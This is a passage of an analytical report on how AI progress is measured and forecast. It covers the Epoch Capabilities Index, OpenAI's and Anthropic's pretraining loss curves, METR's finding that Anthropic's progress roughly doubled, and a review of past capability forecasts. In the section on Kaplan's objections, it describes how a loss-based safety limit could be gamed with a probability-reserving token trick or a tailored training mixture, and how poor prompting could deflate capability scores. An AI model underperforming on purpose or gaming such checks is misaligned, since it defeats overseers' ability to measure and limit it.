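Developers also train models on material that resembles the benchmarks. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reported in 2024 that newer models beat older ones with the same pretraining compute on MMLU and GSM8K, but that the gap largely disappeared once all the models had trained on the same practice material. Such practice is legitimate and may teach useful skills, but it makes progress on a benchmark look broader than it is. Leaked test questions are a separate problem, but Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence that leaks affected frontier models' scores on AIME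 2025.

Outsiders often have to guess how much compute the leading models used. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate how much the company's models take to train. If an outsider's estimate is ten times too high, the model looks ten times less efficient than it is, and a curve fitted to such estimates will have the wrong slope. A company may also never release a large model that turns out badly, so scaling looks more dependable from released models than it was for the people doing it.

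### How the ECI is estimated

Benchmarks get too easy after a year or two, so no single test covers both GPT-3.5 and the models of late 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this through item response theory, a method that testing organisations use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI used the same method to build its index of mathematics benchmarks. Each model *i* has an ability θ, and each test *j* has a difficulty *b* and a slope *a*, which determines how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones:

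$$\text{expected score}_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. The table shows the formula's results for three invented models on two tests, both with a slope of 1.

| Model | Ability | Score on test A (difficulty 0) | Score on test B (difficulty 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 73% | 12% |
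| Y | 3 | 95% | 50% |
| Z | 5 | 99% | 88% |

Suppose model X had taken only test A and model Z only test B. The program could still put X and Z on one scale, because model Y took both tests and its scores show how much harder test B is than test A. Epoch AI then stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Steps on the ECI scale are equal only because its formula defines them that way. Going from X to Y and going from Y to Z are both gains of 2, but the first adds 22 points on test A and the second adds 4. Nobody has an independent way to check that both gains represent the same increase in ability. A different formula could stretch one end of the scale and turn a straight trend into a bent one, so a break in the ECI trend partly reflects the scale and the tests that go into it.

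Frequent releases can look like faster progress, so Epoch AI's April 2026 study prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in the days between record-setting models with interpolated scores. All four showed an acceleration after reasoning models arrived. METR's time horizons and the mathematics index accelerated too, but they don't independently confirm the result, because all three measures rely heavily on coding and mathematics.

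### The claim that pretraining had levelled off

While test scores were improving faster, several prominent researchers argued that gains from pretraining were slowing. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, told Reuters in November 2024 that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. A year later, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he called 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and said that the field was returning to an "age of research", this time with big computers. He argued that the supply of text is finite and that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but not transform what models can do.

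Sara Hooker, who formerly led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in the essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the relationship between training compute and performance had become uncertain and was changing fast. Hooker wrote that small recent models were beating much larger old ones, and that scaling laws had been better at predicting loss than at predicting performance on tasks.

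Both of them made claims about whether more compute was still the best way to get better models, and those claims were consistent with loss continuing to fall as compute grows. Outsiders could not settle the question of compute from test scores, because a higher score might come from a better base model or from better post-training.

### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's losses on its own code to argue that developers should use perplexity as a shared measure of progress. The argument starts from the fact that a program can compress a text into fewer bits if it predicts the text well, because it can give short codes to likely tokens. The number of bits per token is the loss divided by the natural logarithm of 2. On this view, training a language model mostly means building a better compressor, and post-training puts the resulting intelligence to use.

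The table adds perplexities and bits per token to some of the losses. Those for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the last two rows come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| Model or ability | Loss | Perplexity | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 1.31 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.4 | 1.26 |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 1.10 |
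| Further "transformative capabilities" expected | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

These perplexities are far lower than GPT-3's 20.5 on the Penn Treebank, largely because code is more predictable than news text. A loss of 0.69 would mean the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki's post links abilities to levels of loss, but these links are hard to use for prediction. The mathematics milestone involves one model, which probably had more and better reinforcement learning than its predecessors as well as a lower loss. The expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 is extrapolated from a handful of such cases. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

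Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older. The loss started to fall again with GPT-5.3, and by November 2026 OpenAI had models below 0.8. The people who saw a plateau in 2024 and 2025 were therefore right about OpenAI's released models, except GPT-4.5, but wrong if they concluded that more pretraining would bring little improvement.

### Seven times faster

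In their analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take between five and six months at the newer rate and more than three years at the older one.

The factor of seven depends heavily on where the first line starts, because most of the decline before 2026 happened between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Without GPT-3.5, the first line would show the loss falling by only a few thousandths a year, and the ratio would be much larger than seven. The second line also covers less than a year. It is safer to say that the loss hardly changed for almost three years and then fell by at least 0.1 in about a year.

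OpenAI also plotted the losses against dates, whereas scaling laws relate loss to compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the curve as evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining still works, but wanted the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that axis, readers cannot tell whether a steeper fall comes from much larger training runs, better methods at the same size, or the way OpenAI measured the loss.

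### Larger runs or better methods

Companies may have returned to large pretraining runs after a pause. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05 implies that lowering the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 takes roughly 30 times as much compute. They measured that exponent on different text and assumed no lower limit on the loss, so the true factor could be quite different. Still, if OpenAI had kept its base models at about the same size for years while it worked on reasoning, it could have increased compute by about that much once it had the hardware.

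In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, Nesov expected that by the end of 2026 there would be enough new Google chips for Google and Anthropic to offer models with tens of trillions of parameters, about ten times as large as the models of the time. Nesov thought Nvidia's systems would be less suited to models that big, so this explanation fits those two companies better than OpenAI. Even for Anthropic the fit is imperfect, because most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. A mixture-of-experts model can have a large total parameter count and still take modest compute to train, but McCandlish's figures suggest that Anthropic's best models did not depend on enormous training runs.

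Better methods are the main alternative, and AI may have helped to find them. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI's post says that "a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could come as soon as 2027. The word "similar" implies that research breakthroughs drove at least part of the 2026 improvement. If so, Sutskever's prediction of an age of research looks more accurate than his accompanying claim of a plateau. The loss curve can't show whether people or AI agents made the breakthroughs, because a discovery lowers the loss in the same way whoever makes it.

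### Possible measurement errors

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of how it was measured. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having only a small amount of held-out code.

GPT-4o came with a new tokenizer (the method of splitting text into tokens), which may have distorted the comparison with GPT-4. A tokenizer that cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens gives a higher loss per token, because each token contains more information. If the new one produced 10% fewer tokens (an invented figure), GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.81 on GPT-4's scale. Part of the plateau would then be an artefact, and GPT-4o would have been a real improvement in pretraining. But the 2026 decline came long after this change. A second new tokenizer could account for the whole fall from 0.90 to 0.76 only if it split the same code into about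 18% more tokens. That would be an odd choice, because more tokens make a model slower and more expensive to run.

Ord also objected that recent models train on more code than older ones, so a test on code exaggerates their progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against this. Ivanov measured the perplexity of 19 open models on web text, code and miscellaneous documents, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of results were strongly correlated, and the study's main conclusion held for each of them. However, OpenAI's training mixture may have shifted more towards code than those of the open models did.

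### Anthropic's curve and Kaplan's objections

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December, along with Kaplan's reply to OpenAI. The curve starts with Claude 1 in 2023 and ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, on the company's capability index.

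Each company measures loss on its own code, so the two curves can be compared in shape but not in height. The second curve still makes it less likely that a quirk of OpenAI's test sample explains the recent progress. However, both companies test on code and sell coding agents, so a shift towards code in the training data could also explain it.

Pachocki had proposed that laboratories use loss, among other measurements, to set common limits. They would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three problems with using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them:

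- Loss does not register gains from reinforcement learning, which is how o3 could far outscore GPT-4o with almost the same loss.
- A developer can move the number by changing how it arranges the training or formats the evaluation.
- A limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

A developer could get around a limit by adding a step to a finished model that always reserves 10% of the probability for a meaningless token. Every real token then gets only 90% of its original probability, and the loss rises by −log 0.9, or about 0.105. On OpenAI's scale, that is roughly the difference between a model of late 2026 and GPT-4. Software that ignores the meaningless token would restore the original model exactly. An auditor would catch this crude trick, but might miss a subtler one, such as choosing a training mixture that makes the model do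 badly on the test text.

Kaplan instead wants to track several things, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. But a capability index depends on elicitation, so a developer could lower a model's score by testing it with a poor prompt or too little time to reason. Mowshowitz, writing before the reply, accepted that perplexity misses at least half the picture but still wanted every laboratory to publish it, since the trend within one company's models is informative even when the levels are not comparable.

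### How much capability rises at a fixed loss

Ivanov also tried to estimate how much progress would continue if every developer accepted a limit on loss. The 19 models were open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov corrected their losses for differences between tokenizers and fitted a simple formula, in which *L* is the base model's loss, *t* is the release date in years, and *k* and *m* are constants:

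$$\text{ECI}=k-mL+6.9\,t$$

The last term means that, among models with the same loss, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. By this estimate, a limit on loss would slow progress by about half at most.

For OpenAI, the share must have been much higher between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when loss hardly changed and capability rose a lot. The share therefore varies with where developers put their effort. Under a limit, they would put more effort into post-training, so progress at a fixed loss would probably speed up, as Kaplan fears. Ivanov acknowledges that the result may not transfer to closed models under a limit. The date term also includes the effects of everything else that changed over those 18 months, such as longer reasoning and more training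 on benchmark-like problems.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

A few weeks before the loss curves came out, METR published the closest outside look so far at how fast Anthropic is improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens.

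The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimated that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The earlier period already includes the first reasoning models, so this acceleration is in addition to the one Epoch AI found.

The interval understates the uncertainty, because other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a figure near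 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it the rate would have risen only to about 1.2 times the old one. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI's role, and METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

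Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, but said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions matter most for one of the bolder findings, which readers have to take largely on trust. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

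Anthropic's capability scores began to rise faster around October 2025, and OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster around February 2026. AI-assisted research could explain both accelerations, but so could reinforcement learning at Anthropic and larger or better pretraining runs at OpenAI. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need the training compute, loss and capability score for each of one company's models, and neither company has published all three.

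## The record of capability forecasts

Outsiders have forecast capabilities without the data that would explain recent progress, and enough of the forecast dates have passed to check the results. Some forecasts predicted advances too early and others too late. Several of the larger errors occurred because the forecasters' curves left out improvements in elicitation and post-training.

### From compute to useful work

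A forecaster who starts from hardware has to estimate, in turn, the supply of computing power, the loss developers will reach with it, the task scores that correspond to that loss, and the work that models with those scores can do.

The growth rate of computing supply can change. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies the additions by 6.25 and the faster one by 36. If the compute used in training runs grew at the same rate as these additions, a forecaster who extended the 2023 rate would have overestimated it by a factor of 5.8. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, the predicted loss would then be about 8% too low, for example 1.83 instead of 2.00. On a steep S-shaped curve from loss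 to accuracy (with *k* = 20), that error could lead to a forecast score of 84% when the true score is 16%.

Loss is easier to predict than task scores, and nobody has fitted a law that predicts useful work from task scores.

Many forecasters therefore skip the first steps and extend a trend in scores over time. The trend reflects better data and algorithms as well as more compute, but it will continue only if the combined rate of improvement stays the same.

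### A contest on mathematics problems

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised a contest in which forecasters predicted the best future scores on several benchmarks. On MATH, the best model at the time solved about 7% of the problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but Google's Minerva reached 50.3% just before the deadline. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, though by much less, expecting 57% when the best model got 67.5%.

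Minerva was PaLM with further training on scientific and mathematical text. Its 50.3% score came from taking the most common answer among many attempts at each problem. With one attempt per problem, it scored 33.6%. Repeated attempts therefore explain about 17 of the 38 points by which the forecast fell short. The single-attempt score was still far above the forecast, so the forecasters had also underestimated what better training could do. Later models answer nearly all MATH problems correctly.

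### Testing the methods on past data

In a back-test, researchers fit a curve to some results and check whether it predicts the rest. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) used models of 36 sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude in compute. It estimated each model's loss from its size and training data, held out the models with the lowest losses, and fitted an S-shaped curve from loss to score on the others.

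Extrapolations over a tenfold increase in compute had an average error of 6 percentage points on whole benchmarks. That is a fair result for models from different developers, though worse than the 1.5 points Krajewski and colleagues got within a single training recipe. The error grew with distance, and the method worked only where the weaker models had already made some progress. Individual tasks were less predictable. More than half had errors below 10%, but a few had much larger ones.

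Back-tests make a method look somewhat more accurate than it is, because the researcher already knows the results when choosing the curve. A forecast published before the result is a harder test, and there was a good one in early 2025.

### Forecasts with weak and strong elicitation

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast how well AI agents would do in January 2026. An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. A scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools and manages the steps.

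They first compared six methods on 38 older models. Methods that started from the release date mostly beat those that started from training compute, probably because the date also picks up better algorithms. For the forecast they used two steps. A straight line gave the Elo rating of the best model on a given date, where Elo is a score based on which of two models' answers people prefer. An S-shaped curve then turned the rating into a benchmark score:

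$$\text{Elo}=c\cdot\text{date}+d\qquad\qquad \text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\cdot\text{Elo}+b)}}$$

In the back-test, this method was typically off by 9.5 points. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the result was weak evidence of how accurate a forecast almost a year ahead would be.

Pimpale and colleagues fitted the second step twice. The low-elicitation curve used only scores from their own simple scaffold. The high-elicitation curve added the best public results, which often came from scaffolds that other teams had built specially for the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified tests agents on fixing real software bugs, and Cybench tests them on cybersecurity challenges.

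| | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench, January 2026 | 55% | 66% |
| SWE-bench Verified reaches 90% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench reaches 90% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

Both forecasts for a benchmark assume the same Elo rating on the same date, so the 33-point gap between them on SWE-bench Verified comes entirely from elicitation rather than model scale. The researchers had already seen a gap of about this size in one model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with their scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one, a difference of 29 points. On Cybench, where other teams had put in much less effort, the two forecasts were only 11 points apart.

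By mid-December 2025, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified were nearly 80%, according to *The November Revolution*, a chapter on that autumn's releases. The high-elicitation forecast was therefore about 7 points too high and the low one about 26 too low. But the low forecast was for a simple scaffold, so it is fairer to compare it with the benchmark's own leaderboard for a minimal agent, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 74%, 20 points above the forecast. The gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds had shrunk from 29 points to about 6.

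The likely reason is that developers had begun to train models to reason at length and use tools, so a plain scaffold brought out most of what they could do. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for this kind of training, so its forecasts might be too low. On Cybench, even the high forecast looks low. Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the challenges, although it had ten attempts at each.

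Other forecasters overestimated how fast models would improve. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, the AI Futures Project predicted a SWE-bench score of 85% by the end of that August. A commenter on the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out in August that the best model had scored 75%.

### Measuring models by the length of a task

Benchmark percentages stop being useful once models get nearly everything right. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, proposed a measure with no upper limit, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human, though the model usually works much faster.

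METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Contractors with about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The model tries each task six times. METR then fits a curve for its chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t*:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which makes β about 0.8. The curve gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of success on a one-hour task and 26% on an eight-hour one. These are averages, and results varied between tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

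The METR paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later analyses of models released since 2024 put the doubling time at three to four months. At three and a half months, the horizon would grow almost 11-fold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at seven months.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. For example,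 METR may have used stronger contractors for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter, and recent progress slower, than they really are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

### Forecasts of the time horizon

Forecasts of this measure have also been wrong in both directions. Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had seen reasonable arguments for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 if developers greatly scaled up reinforcement learning. GPT-5's horizon was just over a quarter of that. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than before, but without any very large jumps.

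Five months later, a forecaster underestimated progress instead. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls forecasting a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Over the 13 months from Opus 4.5's release to the end of 2026, a five-hour horizon would grow to about 18 hours if it doubled every seven months, and to about 66 hours if it doubled every three and a half. Cotra's median was only slightly above the slower trend.

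It is hard to say how far off the forecast was, because the test had few difficult tasks left. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had enlarged the collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. With so few long tasks that models still fail, choices in the analysis also matter more. A March note from METR (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less, which changes the slope of the trend as well as its height.

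### Tasks that need judgement

METR's tasks are unusually tidy. They come with complete instructions, can be scored by a program, and require no knowledge of a project's history. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire, rather than someone who knows the code, could do in two hours. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

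*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

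The results were still better than a year earlier. On designing tests, METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while 2025 models had been "clearly below" it. Two ratings are too few to establish a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. A doubling time measured on tidy tasks may therefore not apply to choosing a research direction, and no one has a comparable curve for that kind of work.

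### A superhuman AI researcher in 2027

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

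What moved them most was METR's assessment of Anthropic, published days earlier. Its estimates put progress at twice the old rate, or 1.2 times without AI's help, so AI speeds it up by 2/1.2, or about 1.7 times. The forecasters then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in research taste (skill at choosing what to investigate) | July or September 2027 |
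| Exponential growth in how much staff say AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the benefit of each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, adjusted to match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of the methods extrapolate from the same recent speed-up at one company. METR's wider range for the overall speed-up, from 1.3 to 3 times, would also put AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.1 times.

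The group's own record is mixed. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November. The 1.7-fold figure came five months earlier than *AI 2027* had forecast, though *AI 2027* had predicted faster progress on SWE-bench than occurred. A result the group's forecasts had considered so unlikely is a good reason to bring the dates forward, but also to distrust the model that now produces them. In the group's defence, the straight-line method assumes only that the recent rate continues for about a year, without further acceleration.

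Additional hardware contributes little over so short a period. At the current rate estimated by Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter would be about 2.5 times larger in a year. A forecast of much faster progress in 2027 therefore depends mainly on AI making better use of the available chips. If most research ideas have to wait for a large training run, faster researchers will help less. The supply of hardware matters more over a longer period, since a hundredfold increase takes about five years at 2.5-fold a year but only two and a half years at the 2023 rate. Claude Fable 5.2's record ECI score of 174 was above the trend for reasoning models. This is consistent with an acceleration, though Bogaart and colleagues stress that it is one data point.

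### Records of work inside the companies

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts like this rest on benchmarks that look nothing like real work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often agents succeed at tasks their employees assign. Naam converted the models' ECI scores into METR-style time horizons. At 80% success, these horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's for the same models.

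The gap was even wider for the best model available on 1 September. Its 80% horizon was 26.7 hours by Naam's conversion, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam adds that OpenAI's estimate grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or the METR trend would imply.

OpenAI gives a less bleak account in *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September. It announced that the company had met its goal, set a year earlier, of having an "automated research intern" by that month. The term means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, OpenAI released the data Naam uses. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour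 research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time on complex code for running models.

If agents complete nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours, their 50% horizon is probably around two hours. That is about ten times the 80% horizon in Naam's comparison, whereas the ratio for GPT-5 on METR's tasks was 5.5. One explanation for the larger ratio, which Naam discusses in an addendum, is that some real tasks are impossible. For example, an employee may ask for something that depends on a missing file, and no model can do it, however short the task is. Suppose 10% of tasks are impossible and a model's success on the rest follows GPT-5's curve. To reach 80% overall, the model must succeed on 89% of the possible tasks. Its 80% horizon falls from 25 minutes to 11, while its 50% horizon falls only from 137 minutes to about 104.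 If 20% of tasks were impossible, no model would have an 80% horizon.

Part of the large ratio may come from the choice of 80%, and part from converting ECI scores into hours. The 26.7-hour figure is an estimate from that conversion, and it lies beyond the range METR considered reliable for its older tasks. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, and the AI Futures forecast is mostly about Anthropic's models.

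The best general reply to Naam is that AI can be worse at some tasks and still improve at them quickly. Benjamin Todd (2026) makes this case in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, arguing that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. If real-work horizons are 40 times shorter than benchmark horizons but double every four months, they will reach today's benchmark horizons in under two years. This answers Naam's point about the size of the gap but not the one about its growth, and four months of data from one company are not enough to establish how fast real-work horizons are rising.

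Agents also don't need to work alone to speed up research. A researcher who can quickly spot a bad result gains a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time. Naam's data are therefore good evidence that METR's horizons don't show the length of job a company can hand over unsupervised, but weaker evidence about the overall pace of progress. The AI Futures forecast, however, requires AI to do the judging as well, and METR's judgement tasks suggest that models are furthest behind at this.

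### Surveys of experts

Most surveyed experts have expected slower change, though their answers depend on the question. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some respondents when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. They asked others when machines could take over every occupation, and the combined answer was a 50% chance by 2116. The two questions are nearly equivalent, so the 69-year gap suggests that few respondents had a settled date in mind.

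The Forecasting Research Institute is asking the same panel new questions about concrete outcomes every month for three years. The panel includes more than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from the AI industry. In results published in November 2025, the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks, and a 28% chance to a "slow" one, in which AI remains a useful assistant.

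The AI Futures forecasters think something at least as dramatic is likely about three years sooner. But the panel answered a year before METR's assessment of Anthropic came out, and its members may have changed their minds since.
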